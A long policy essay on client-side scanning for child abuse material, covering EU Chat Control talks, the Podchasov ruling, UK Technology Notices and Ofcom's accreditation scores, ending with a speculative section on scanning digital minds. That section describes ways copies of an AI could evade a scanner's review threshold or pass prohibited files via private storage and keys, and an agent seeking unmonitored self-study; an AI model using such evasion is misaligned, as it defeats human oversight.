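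In a July 2022 joint opinion on the Commission's proposal, the EDPB and EDPS warned that orders could affect every user of a messaging service and that the conditions for granting them were too vague to prevent abuse. They feared the law could in effect lead to general and indiscriminate scanning of almost all kinds of electronic communication.

The Council's Legal Service, which advises the governments, reached a similar conclusion in a leaked opinion from April 2023 (Council of the EU, 2023). It said that an order to scan a messaging service would mean searching the content of everybody's messages, including those of people with no connection to any crime, and would probably be unlawful unless it was limited to people with a suspected link to child sexual abuse.

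Commission officials replied in a paper they described as unofficial, which defends detection orders as "targeted, carefully balanced and proportionate". An order would apply only where a significant risk remained, for a limited time and after an independent decision. Supporters can add that a scanner does not give general access in the ordinary sense, because software makes the comparison and a person sees only what it flags.

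The dispute depends largely on whether software interferes with a message's privacy if it checks the message and discards the result. Supporters of scanning say it doesn't. The 2022 proposal allowed both hash matching and classifiers. The supporters' argument is reasonable for hash matching with a very low error rate, because people would rarely learn anything about an innocent message. It is weaker for a classifier that sends thousands of innocent pictures to human reviewers.

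EU law also forbids national governments from imposing a general duty on online services to monitor what users do. The Commission argued that the ban applies to national governments, and that its proposal respected the balance of rights behind the ban. The ban does not cover voluntary scanning, so opponents of that practice rely on the Charter.

### Podchasov v. Russia

In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe and not to the EU, ruled on a 2017 order from Russia's security service to the encrypted messenger Telegram. The order required Telegram to hand over the information needed to decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism. Telegram refused, saying it could not comply without weakening the encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, complained that the order threatened his privacy.

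The court agreed with him. It found that requiring companies to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages risked forcing them to weaken encryption for all users, which was disproportionate to the aim. It also condemned the Russian rules that required companies to store everyone's messages and give the security service direct access to them.

The ruling matters to the EU because every EU country belongs to the human rights convention that the court applies, and the EU's Charter must offer at least the same protection. It does not settle the status of client-side scanning, because the judges were considering decryption and not a scanner that reveals only matches. The critics still have the better reading of the court's reasoning. The judges objected to exposing everyone in order to reach a few, and a reporting scanner on every phone raises the same objection. A defender could respond that a scanner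 leaves the encryption unchanged and hands over no key.

Russia had asked about six named people, so the case also shows that limiting orders to suspects does not by itself solve the problem. If an EU judge ordered WhatsApp to scan one suspect's encrypted messages, WhatsApp would need a scanner it could switch on remotely, and it would probably have to include that scanner in everyone's app. Parliament's position avoids this by excluding encrypted services as well as requiring suspicion.

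### The case that scanning is proportionate

Supporters of scanning base their case on children's rights, which the Charter also protects. The Commission argues that victims suffer again each time someone shares an image of their abuse. On this view, victims have a privacy interest too, since such an image may be the most private record of them that exists.

Supporters also point to the scale of the problem. According to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online*, companies and others made more than 20.5 million reports of suspected abuse material in 2024. Reports involving AI-generated material rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. The Council's June note credits voluntary detection with helping police identify and rescue victims. In February 2026, 109 organisations called for a strong law (IWF, 2026). Two days before the interim rules lapsed, the IWF's *Joint Statement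 Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) warned that companies were about to lose the legal clarity they needed to search for abuse material.

This is a serious argument for allowing some scanning of unencrypted messages. It is less persuasive as a case for scanning everyone's messages, because showing that to be proportionate requires evidence that narrower measures would achieve much less. That evidence is still missing, since the Commission's own evaluation could not connect reports with convictions. This doesn't show that scanning fails, but a government that wants to search everyone's messages should be able to show what the search achieves.

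### From encryption to suspicion

By November 2025 neither Parliament nor the Council wanted to make companies scan encrypted messages. That ended the most visible part of the dispute but did not resolve the lawyers' objection to searching everyone's messages, encrypted or not. The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Is scanning compulsory? | Whose content? | What may companies search for? | End-to-end encrypted messages |
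|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, May 2022 | Yes, under a detection order | Everyone on the service | Known and new material, grooming | Included |
| Parliament, November 2023 | Yes, under a judge's order | Suspected users or groups | Known and new material | Excluded |
| Council, November 2025 | No | Everyone, if the company chooses | Known and new material, grooming | No duty to scan |
| Regulation 2026/1881, July 2026 | No | Everyone, if the company chooses | Known and new material, grooming | Excluded |

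The Council's version lets companies choose whether to scan, but gives their users no choice. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, said that mass surveillance without suspicion is still unlawful when companies can choose whether to do it (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The Council's lawyers raised a similar objection to the latest draft in June 2026, Meister reports. They objected that it still involved a general search of private communications, but saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content.

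Parliament's negotiators now want searches limited to specific users, with a judge's approval, and to known material, whereas the 2023 position also allowed searches for new material. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, said that any text allowing mass surveillance would be illegal and would not survive in court (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

Searching only suspects also makes a scanner's flags more reliable. In the earlier example, where one item in a million was illegal, fewer than one in a thousand of the scanner's flags were right. If one in a thousand of the suspects' items is illegal, about 47% of the same scanner's flags are right.

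Many governments doubt that orders limited to suspects would be useful. They argue that police who already have a suspect can request that person's data from the company and examine it themselves. Limiting the search to suspects largely gives up the ability to find people whom nobody suspected. This is the best practical argument for general scanning, but those who make it concede that the search has to include people against whom there is no evidence.

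EU governments also disagree among themselves. After talks on 29 September 2026, Ireland, which now chairs the Council, reported that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments rejected orders against specific users, while others rejected orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning, according to Alexandersson. Some might accept safeguards on voluntary scanning, such as a search plan, a review afterwards or a limit to certain parts of a service.

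A leaked German cable of 18 November gives the positions in more detail. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* reports that at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known material, new material and grooming. Others wanted to leave out grooming, and some wanted known material only. France described giving up the scanning of encrypted messages as a concession to Parliament. France and Hungary insisted that grooming remain within the scope of the searches.

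### The talks in December 2026

Accounts of the provisional agreement differ on whether the law covers encrypted communications. Meister describes them as excluded. The Council's note of 22 June describes them as included, but with a clause under which the law does not weaken or circumvent cybersecurity measures and creates no duty to decrypt messages or provide access to them. Both versions rule out a detection order against an encrypted messenger. They may differ for a company that chooses to scan on its users' phones, because the Council's clause does not necessarily forbid voluntary scanning.

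This difference became important on 1 December 2026, when the French news outlet Contexte published a paper in which Ireland proposes removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted communications from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning, Reuter reports. No company would have to install a scanner. However, the planned law would require services with an identified risk of abuse to take suitable measures against it, and the Council wants voluntary scanning to count as such a measure. A company under pressure to show that it was doing enough might find it hard to refuse to scan.

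The proposal also puts the rest of the deal at risk, because Parliament would discuss detection only if encrypted messages were protected. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed a new open letter against the plans before the ambassadors met.

The ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new negotiating mandate. Writing that afternoon, Reuter did not report the outcome and called an agreement on schedule far from certain. Negotiators from all three institutions are due to meet on 8 December. According to the leaked cable, Ireland had considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and appealing to the leaders of the political groups, though it denied having contacted those leaders.

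In *Chat Control*, Alexandersson (2026) lists four possible outcomes: voluntary scanning, compulsory scanning, targeted orders against suspects, or voluntary scanning combined with targeted orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital-rights group, rejects the combination. He told Reuter that mass surveillance plus additional measures is not a compromise between mass surveillance and targeted measures.

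Ireland has a reason to hurry because Lithuania takes over the Council presidency in January and, according to a Brussels source whom Alexandersson describes as usually well informed, has said it will not put any effort into the law. The same source says the governments have discussed abandoning Chat Control 2 if they can make the interim rules permanent. If there is no agreement, those rules still allow companies to scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028.

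## What can UK law require?

While the EU argued over detection orders, Britain passed a law with a similar power. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order an online service to look for child abuse material, even in private messages. Ofcom calls this order a Technology Notice. The sections that create the power mention neither encryption nor client-side scanning. But a notice to an encrypted messenger, like an EU detection order, would probably mean scanning on the phone. Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) makes the same prediction.

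### What a Technology Notice can demand

Ofcom can issue a notice ordering a company to use accredited technology, which is a tool that Ofcom or someone it appoints has certified against published accuracy standards. It can instead order the company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or source a tool that meets those standards. For messaging services and social media, the options depend on the content.

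| | Terrorism content | Child abuse content |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Accredited technology | Accredited technology, or best endeavours to develop or source it |
| Private messages | No power | Accredited technology, or best endeavours to develop or source it |

Ofcom therefore cannot order anyone to search private messages for terrorist material. But this distinction between the two kinds of content depends only on the law's wording, which Parliament could change with a short amendment.

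The category of child abuse content also covers more than photos and videos. The offences that define it include possessing a "paedophile manual", sexual activity offences against children, and arranging or encouraging such offences, according to Ofcom's annual report on the power (2026). A notice could therefore, in principle, require a tool that scans text.

A notice may require the company to find the material and take it down, or to prevent people from encountering it. The IWF's upload prevention would seem to satisfy a notice that requires only prevention. Another part of the Act requires companies to report child abuse content to the National Crime Agency (NCA). A company that learned of a match would therefore probably have to report it, but it would have nothing to report if the result stayed on the phone.

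An order to use accredited technology also requires the company to make any changes to its service that the technology needs to work effectively. For an encrypted messenger, that could mean adding a scanner to the app. The order can last up to 36 months, a year longer than the longest detection order allowed by the European Commission's draft. It can cover only the service's operation in the UK or its effect on UK users.

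### The steps before a notice

Unlike a detection order, a Technology Notice needs no approval from a court or another independent body, although the company can appeal against it.

Ofcom must first commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert who advises on whether to issue the notice and what to put in it. It then sends the company a warning notice that summarises the report and names the technology it is considering. Once the company has had time to respond, Ofcom decides whether the notice is necessary and proportionate. It must consider how common the material is on the service, how much harm it does and what the company already does about it.

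Before Ofcom orders a company to use a particular tool, it must also consider the effect on free expression, the risk of breaking privacy law, the danger to journalists and their sources, and whether something less intrusive would work. The Act does not require Ofcom to consider these four matters specifically when it orders a company to develop or source a tool, though the general test of necessity and proportionality still applies. This is partly reasonable, because nobody can assess the privacy risks of a tool that does not exist yet. But a company could spend years building a scanner for private messages before Ofcom had to consider those matters specifically.

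After reviewing a notice, Ofcom can issue another without a new expert report or warning, although it must consult the company.

### Levy and Robinson's case, and Anderson's reply

The most detailed case for scanning from British officials is Levy and Robinson's 2022 paper, written in a personal capacity while Parliament was considering the bill. They thought the public argument about encryption was too general to be useful. They divide online child sexual abuse into seven kinds of activity, including grooming, the exchange of images between offenders, consensual image-sharing between teenagers, and live-streamed abuse that offenders pay to watch. A technique that suits one of these may be useless or harmful for another.

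Levy and Robinson also considered what a company could do without reading messages. It can still see metadata, such as who contacts whom and how often, and might notice an adult sending messages to dozens of children he doesn't know. They doubted that this would often give police enough evidence to act, whereas an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime. If they are right, a company that adopts end-to-end encryption loses evidence that it cannot replace by analysing metadata.

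They acknowledged the risks that Abelson and colleagues had described, but argued that many of them depended on the design. The risk of a tampered list, for instance, might be reduced if child-protection groups in several countries could vouch for its contents. This is a strong answer to the claim that client-side scanning can never be safe, but it does not show that any particular scanner is safe.

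Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge and Edinburgh who co-wrote *Bugs in our Pockets*, replied to Levy and Robinson in October 2022 with *Chat Control or Child Protection?*. He welcomed their attention to different kinds of harm but doubted that software could reliably recognise grooming or terrorist recruitment in text. He also thought they were wrong to approach the debate from the position of intelligence agencies, and wanted to start with children at risk of violence. Protecting those children is mostly local work for police officers, social workers and teachers, and Anderson called replacing these people with artificial intelligence "magical thinking".

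Anderson's doubts about software are a strong argument against a law requiring automatic grooming reports to the police, but a weaker one against Levy and Robinson's proposal, which only warns the child. His point about local services is a good argument about where to spend public money, but a company could block known images at its own expense without taking social workers off their cases.

### The government's prototypes

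In November 2021 the government's Safety Tech Challenge Fund awarded up to £85,000 each to five projects for detecting abuse material on end-to-end encrypted services. Some projects matched images against lists, while others used classifiers to detect nudity and estimate age.

REPHRAIN, a British research centre on privacy and online harm, evaluated the five prototypes independently and published its findings in February 2023. Its researchers, led by Claudia Peersman, consulted other experts on the evaluation criteria, which included security, privacy, fairness and accountability. None of the tools was designed to weaken or break the encryption protocol, but the researchers concluded that a service could not guarantee its users' confidentiality if software monitored everything they meant to send privately before it was encrypted. In July 2023 Awais Rashid, REPHRAIN's director, said that the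 tools would compromise privacy at large and had no built-in safeguards to stop someone repurposing them to monitor other communications.

Ministers cited the same projects as evidence that such technology was possible. Both positions have some support, because the prototypes left the encryption intact and REPHRAIN objected to what was done to messages before encryption. Five small prototypes cannot show what a better-funded team might build. But the missing safeguards matter, because the government had chosen these projects to demonstrate that scanning and privacy were compatible.

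### The 2023 promise on technical feasibility

WhatsApp and Signal had said they would not weaken their encryption to comply with the bill, and Signal had threatened to leave the country. On 6 September 2023, near the end of the bill's passage, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where this was "technically feasible" and where technology had been accredited as detecting only child abuse content. If no suitable technology existed, Ofcom could not require its use, but it could tell companies to try to develop it.

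Many newspapers reported this as a retreat, while the government insisted that its policy had not changed. The bill already required accreditation, but the words "technically feasible" do not appear in the sections on Technology Notices. British courts sometimes consult a minister's statement when a law is ambiguous, but a later government could interpret the power differently without asking Parliament to amend the law.

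It is also unclear whether a scanner would count as feasible if it could run on a phone, as Apple's could have, or only if it also preserved the privacy that users expect from encryption. In its response to Ofcom's consultation on the power, the IWF asked Ofcom to interpret "technically feasible" broadly enough to include innovative measures, not only those already in wide use. It also advised Ofcom not to describe its powers in a way that "diminishes the threat" of a notice. A company might add a scanner to avoid receiving a notice, so the power could have an effect even if Ofcom never used it.

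### How a scanner earns accreditation

In May 2026, Ofcom sent the government its advice on accuracy and a full draft of the standards, which the minister was free to change. On 4 September, the government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.

The draft, in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), contains 16 objectives under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. For each objective, the developer of a tool answers a set of questions and submits evidence. An assessor awards 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 if the evidence is missing or seems misleading. The score for an objective is

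100 × points awarded / (5 × number of questions).

The most demanding objective concerns performance metrics, where a tool must score at least 80. Suppose Ofcom asks five questions about them, each graded out of 5. A developer with grades of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 gets 21 of 25 possible points, a score of 84, and passes. With grades of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, the developer gets 17 points, a score of 68, and fails. Grades of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0 give a score of exactly 80, so a developer could pass without any acceptable evidence on one question.

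The pass mark for every other objective is 40. One of these objectives covers resistance to deliberate attacks, such as those on NeuralHash. If it also had five questions, strong evidence on two and none on the other three would be enough to pass.

A tool must also score at least 60 on each of the four principles, counting all the questions under that principle together. Finally, it needs an overall score of at least 60, calculated as

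0.3T + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.1M,

where T, F, R and M are the scores for technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. This last requirement adds nothing. The four weights add up to 1, so a tool with at least 60 on every principle always has at least 60 overall.

These grades measure the quality of the evidence, so a score of 84 does not mean that a scanner is right 84% of the time. The developer must have tested the tool's false positive rate, and the results must have supported a decision that the tool suits its intended setting. But the draft sets no maximum false positive rate. A developer who thoroughly documents a poor rate could earn 5 points, while one with a better tool but less documentation earns 1. An assessor could still refuse to accept that a very inaccurate tool was suitable for private messages, but could not cite a numerical limit.

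Ofcom could have set a maximum false positive rate. The false positive rate does not depend on how rare the prohibited material is, unlike the share of flags that are correct, so the same limit could have applied to every service. If Ofcom had set the limit at, say, one in 100 million, developers and the public would have known how many mistakes the law allowed.

### Why Ofcom did not require independent tests

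Ofcom had considered running competing tools on the same data, or having an outside assessor do so. In May it backed an audit-based assessment instead and rejected compulsory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

A common test would have needed a large, lawfully held collection of real abuse material and a great deal of innocent content. Ofcom had explained in an annex to its consultation that someone would have to check the collection, keep it up to date and reduce the risk that developers had already trained their tools on the same items. In its reply to the consultation responses, Ofcom said it had deliberately based the standards on principles so that they could apply to tools for both terrorism and child abuse content. It also pointed out that when it accredits a tool, it does not yet know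 which service might have to use it. Before issuing a notice, it would consider whether independent tests of the tool's compatibility with that service were appropriate.

The NCA argued that testing different tools on the same datasets, including real abuse images, could help build trust in the results. It also wanted the datasets to have a stated ratio of innocent to illegal content. Videntifier, which makes image-matching tools, suggested that developers report their results against named industry databases or a standard test set. X wanted continuous evaluation, including on its own platform.

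The NCA's ratio would have dealt with a serious weakness in the standards Ofcom advised, which let developers use test data with any proportion of innocent content. This can hide the base-rate problem, since Ofcom accepts that the tools will run mainly where almost everything is innocent. Ofcom faces real practical difficulties, but they don't explain why it could not at least require developers to report results at a realistic ratio. The optional tests before a notice partly address this, but they come after a tool has been accredited.

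Cyacomb (formerly Cyan Forensics), one of the five companies the government had funded, wanted Ofcom to accredit hash matching in general instead of assessing each product. Ofcom was right to refuse, because two products can use the same perceptual hash but make very different numbers of mistakes if one accepts looser matches than the other.

Ofcom's consultation drew just over 800 responses, 782 of them through a campaign by the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation. These respondents urged Ofcom to assess the harm that a scanner might itself cause, including to encryption, and raised the risk that someone could rebuild pictures from their digital fingerprints. Ofcom replied that it would consider such risks when deciding whether to issue a notice to a particular company. Accreditation therefore does not certify that a scanner is safe to put in an encrypted messenger.

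### Ofcom's statement of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, in reply to campaigners who wanted phones to scan for abuse material, Ofcom said that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices" (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The statement accompanied new codes of practice, which set out how companies can meet their ordinary duties under the Act. If Parliament approves the codes, they will take effect in February 2027.

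Under the codes, large platforms will have to search for known and new abuse material, but only in content that users share publicly. For encrypted group chats, Ofcom's guidance lets a platform judge the whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms supported by a police report. This avoids reading the messages, but Ofcom acknowledged that it "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". A platform does not have to follow the rules if doing so would materially compromise the security of its service, but high costs or the need for a redesign are not enough on their own.

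Section 121 applies to the companies that run services, and the statement about devices does not limit it. Ofcom cannot order Apple, as the maker of the iPhone, to build a scanner into the phone. It could order a messaging company to put one in its app, because the app is part of the service, even though the scanner would run on the user's phone. Apple also runs iMessage, so it might receive a notice as a messaging provider.

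Martin writes that the accuracy standards came into force in September, but that by mid-November Ofcom had not announced that it had accredited any tool. Ofcom cannot order a company to use a tool until it has accredited that tool. The other kind of notice doesn't need an accredited tool, since its purpose is to produce one. Ofcom has published its guidance and the government has published the standards, so Ofcom could now start the process of ordering a company to develop or source a scanner. It would still have to obtain the expert report, issue the warning and decide that the order was proportionate. An encrypted messaging service would probably challenge that decision in court, and could cite *Podchasov v. Russia* because the UK belongs to the human rights convention applied in that case.

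### Phones that block pictures

A duty on device makers would need a new law, and Parliament has considered several versions in 2026. Lord Nash, a Conservative peer who has declared investments in many software companies, proposed one as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. It would have obliged the government to require software that prevents people from creating, viewing or sharing abuse material on smartphones and tablets supplied for use in the UK, and later on other devices, according to the text published by the UK Parliament. An earlier version, in Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Lord Nash contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, would also have covered live-streams and private communications. Nash spoke about his proposal again in March (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The bill has since become law, but the government was still only considering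 such a duty in December.

In June the government gave Apple and Google three months to show how they would stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on phones and tablets. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told the House of Commons on 8 September that both companies had made significant commitments but had not gone far enough. According to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), she promised a law requiring protections on the device but would reconsider if the companies solved the problem first.

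The law would require phones to block nude images everywhere, including in the camera and other companies' apps. Nudity filters would be on by default, and only adults who had verified their age could get past them. These principles come from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), which also gives the main argument for acting on the device: in 2024, 91% of the abuse reports recorded by the IWF contained images that children had made themselves. Offenders often coerce or trick children into making such pictures, then use them for blackmail. A filter in the camera might stop a child from taking a new picture, which a list of known images cannot do.

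This plan is also client-side scanning, and resembles Apple's Communication Safety without the option to continue. The published principles do not require the phone to report anyone. But a scanner that covers the camera and every app has to run in the operating system, which is the riskiest place for it. The filter would also apply to adults who did not want to prove their age.

Lynch (2026), in *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones*, reports that on 1 December Nandy said the government was also considering requiring all smartphones to carry software that blocks child sexual abuse material. Some 50 Labour MPs were reportedly among those calling for such blocking. Adults could remove the nudity filter by verifying their age, but this software would be aimed at adult offenders too. To block new images as well as listed ones, it would need a classifier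 that could tell a child from a young adult, and the classifier's mistakes would stop adults from taking or viewing lawful pictures.

By contrast, a clause proposed for the UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* would have ruled out interpreting that law as authorising "routine or indiscriminate monitoring" of private communications or of data on personal devices.

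## Where would the scanner sit for a digital mind?

The scanners described so far run on a person's device, which is separate from the brain she thinks with. A digital mind would think on the same hardware that sends its messages, so a scanner at its encryption boundary might check its thoughts as well as its messages, depending on where that boundary lies.

Digital minds are still largely hypothetical, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes, and almost nobody has written about scanning one at its boundary. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), almost nobody has tried to work out what legal protections for digital people could look like. Any account of a boundary scanner for minds therefore extrapolates from phone scanning. The most relevant arguments come from philosophers and lawyers who were writing about notebooks, brain sensors and the inspection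 of computers, and who did not apply them to boundary scanning.

### From phone to mind

A phone can work with plaintext because its owner usually carries it. A digital mind would run on its host's machine, so it would need all of its thinking encrypted, not only its messages. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a similar approach to brain recordings as a possible long-term direction for the field. In this approach, called encrypted processing, a system analyses the recordings without ever obtaining them in readable form.

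The scanner would have to run inside the protected area, after a message is complete but before it is encrypted. A scanner on the host's side would either receive only ciphertext or expose the message to the host. The other parts of Apple's design also have counterparts, but none is an exact match.

| On the phone | For a digital mind | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| The phone | The host's hardware | The person whose photos Apple checked owned the phone, but the mind does not own its machine |
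| A photo on its way to iCloud | An input or output | Apple checked one kind of file going one way, but inputs and outputs are a mind's only contact with the world |
| The list of known images | A list of prohibited items | Much of the harm a mind might do in writing would be new, so no list would contain it |
| The threshold of about 30 matches | The same | A mind can copy itself, so someone has to decide whose matches count together |
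| The human reviewer | The same | A fast mind could produce flagged messages more quickly than people can read them |
| Turning off iCloud Photos | Nothing | A mind could avoid the scan only by ceasing to communicate |

Suppose a mind makes nine copies of itself and each of the ten has its own count toward the threshold of 30 matches. Together they could send 290 prohibited items, 29 each, without a reviewer being able to open any of them. If all ten shared one count, three matches from each would reach the threshold. A person could also spread her photos over ten accounts, but all ten would still belong to her.

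In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively suggest that closely related AIs may have collective rights and responsibilities. That would support a shared count, under which copies could lose their privacy because of another copy's behaviour.

### Four transmissions from one mind

Suppose a digital mind runs on rented servers. It writes to a friend, saves private notes to remote storage, passes data between two data centres that each run part of it, and messages a copy of itself. All of this is encrypted before it leaves a machine, so a scanner placed wherever encryption begins would check all of it.

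The letter to the friend is speech, so the arguments for and against scanning the dog photo apply to it with little change. The main difference is that the scanner would cover every conversation the digital mind has, whereas a person who dislikes having her messages scanned can still talk to her friend over dinner.

The closest published discussion concerns robots. In *From Chat Control to Robot Control*, Akalin and Giaretta (2026) argue that the EU's proposed law defines communication services broadly enough to include some telepresence robots. One of their examples is AV1, a small robot that sits in a classroom in place of a child who cannot come to school. The child takes part in lessons through it, so a scanner in the robot could monitor everything she said in class, whereas a scanner in a messaging app would check only what she typed. Akalin and Giaretta describe this as a risk but do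 not predict it. Even in their example, the child can switch off the robot and talk to her parents.

The traffic between the two data centres, by contrast, is part of the mind's thinking, like the signals between the two halves of a human brain. The host may have divided the mind between two buildings only because one was full, and that decision should not expose the mind's reasoning to a scanner. It makes more sense to draw the boundary around the whole mind than around each machine. Abelson and colleagues' analysis of phones supports this, since they count a private space as a client wherever it is hosted.

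Two minds joined by a fast link might escape the scan under this rule by claiming to be one mind. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, describes a similar problem for humans in Thought Economics' *A new dawn of brain tracking and hacking is coming*. She says that if two people solved a problem together by connecting their brains directly, it would be very difficult to disentangle one from the other.

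### Are private notes part of the mind?

The private notes are the hardest case. They are also the closest to what Apple planned, because its scanner would have checked photos on their way to storage, not messages.

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that part of a person's mind can lie outside her body. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he decides to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, remembers the address and walks there too.

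Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street. He and Otto have different beliefs, although nothing inside their heads differs.

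Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, and he automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this feature is necessary.

A digital mind's notes could have all four. Suppose the mind can hold only a day's events in its internal memory and reads its notes every morning to find out what it has promised to do. A scanner on its storage would read its memories as it formed them. If the scanner blocked an innocent note, the mind would lose a memory, whereas the woman with the dog photo would still have the picture on her phone. An archive of old drafts that the mind never reopened would be much less like Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers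 accept that there may be no definite answer about whether intermediate cases count as part of the mind, but a scanner has to treat each file one way or the other before it leaves.

Critics doubt that the notebook contains Otto's beliefs. The philosopher Brie Gertler considers the claim that it does more contentious than Clark and Chalmers' other claim, that a device such as a calculator can be part of how someone thinks. One common objection is that ink on paper means something only because people have agreed how to read it, while a brain state can be about a museum without a reader. Another is that Otto has to look at his notebook, as he would a street sign, whereas Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply that the comparison with a street sign assumes what the critics need to prove. If Otto and his notebook form a single system, information that passes between them does not come from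 outside it.

These objections are weaker against a digital mind. It might store data in the same format in its internal memory and its outside storage, and retrieve it from both in the same way. The host could even move a file from one to the other without the mind noticing. Critics would then have little basis for objecting except the file's location, and Clark and Chalmers argue that location alone does not decide what counts as a belief.

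Scanning the notes might be justified even if they are part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers suggest only that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Police with a warrant can read a diary, however much of its owner's thinking it contains. An overseer could exempt storage that only the mind can open, but the mind could then store a prohibited file there and send a friend the key. The key would look like any other random number, and the friend could collect the file unscanned.

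### Messages between copies

Whether a message to a copy is speech depends on whether the copy is someone else. A second after copying, the two have the same memories and aims, so a message between them is much like a reminder a person writes to herself. After ten years, they may have little in common. Bostrom and Shulman point out that two copies could be more closely related than a person is to the person she was long ago.

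Clark and Chalmers make the line even harder to draw. They think that in an unusually close couple, one partner's beliefs might play the same role for the other as the notebook plays for Otto, and that some social activity may be more like thought than communication. If they are right, even messages between minds that were never copies of each other could count as thinking.

*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that its basic categories might no longer fit. Copies of a digital mind are a good example, because a right to private correspondence assumes we can tell how many people are corresponding.

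An overseer would have a stronger reason to scan messages between copies of a mind than to scan the mind's notes. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas that spread from one AI agent to another through their messages. Copies would be especially vulnerable because they share weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a mind until an attack worked, then use it on all the others.

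The conversations printed in *Mind Viruses* also show how difficult an overseer's decisions could be. In one, an agent running on a model called Flash 3 proposes that AI agents should have a right to study their own internal workings without a third party in between. An overseer might see this as the start of an attempt to escape control. But if the agents were minds with interests of their own, the proposal would also be political speech, which is the hardest kind of content to justify blocking.

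It seems most reasonable to treat messages between copies as speech once the copies run separately and can act on their own, because a message can then harm a recipient who did not write it. But this is a practical rule, and a mind that thinks by dividing its work among short-lived copies would have a good case for an exception.

### Thoughts that never leave

A boundary scanner would leave much of the mind's activity private, including a plan that it considered and rejected or an angry letter that it composed and never sent. Similarly, *Towards a Governance Framework for Brain Data* (2021) points out that people's mental privacy can in principle survive even constant monitoring of their behaviour, because their inner speech and the actions they never carry out remain hidden.

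Devices that record brain activity have led lawyers and ethicists to begin calling for legal protection of this inner area. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* cites Ienca and Andorno's discussion of mental privacy, cognitive liberty and mental integrity as candidate human rights, but treats mental privacy as an open issue. Chile and four US states have passed laws on brain recordings, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*. These measures protect humans, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that digital people would by default have no legally protected rights.

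In the Thought Economics interview, Farahany distinguishes freedom of thought from mental privacy. She says freedom of thought is absolute and should cover a narrow core, the inner monologue and the complex thoughts and images in a person's mind, while mental privacy covers more but can sometimes give way to the interests of society. In Nautilus' *Will Neurotech Force Us to Update Human Rights?* (2022), she says privacy should be the default and the law should have to carve out any exceptions. She told the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences in an interview that an exception allowing access to brain data must be narrowly tailored to a specific purpose.

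If Farahany's view extends to digital minds, boundary scanning does fairly well on her strictest test because it never scans the inner monologue. Scanning private notes is harder to defend. She says half of a person's extended personality is already stored in her phone, which suggests notes deserve at least the relative protection of mental privacy. Checking every note a mind saves, even without suspicion, is hardly a narrow exception to that protection.

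The alternative to scanning at the boundary is to scan the mind's thoughts directly. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses "thought logging", the continuous recording of what an AI system believes and wants. Chalmers writes that logging a human's thoughts without consent would violate her privacy. Few people think current AI systems have privacy rights, but he considers it possible that future systems will be conscious, rational agents with a moral status like ours. People would then have to weigh those systems' privacy against the safety benefits of logging, which he does not expect to be easy. Boundary scanning would avoid much of this conflict because it records no thoughts.

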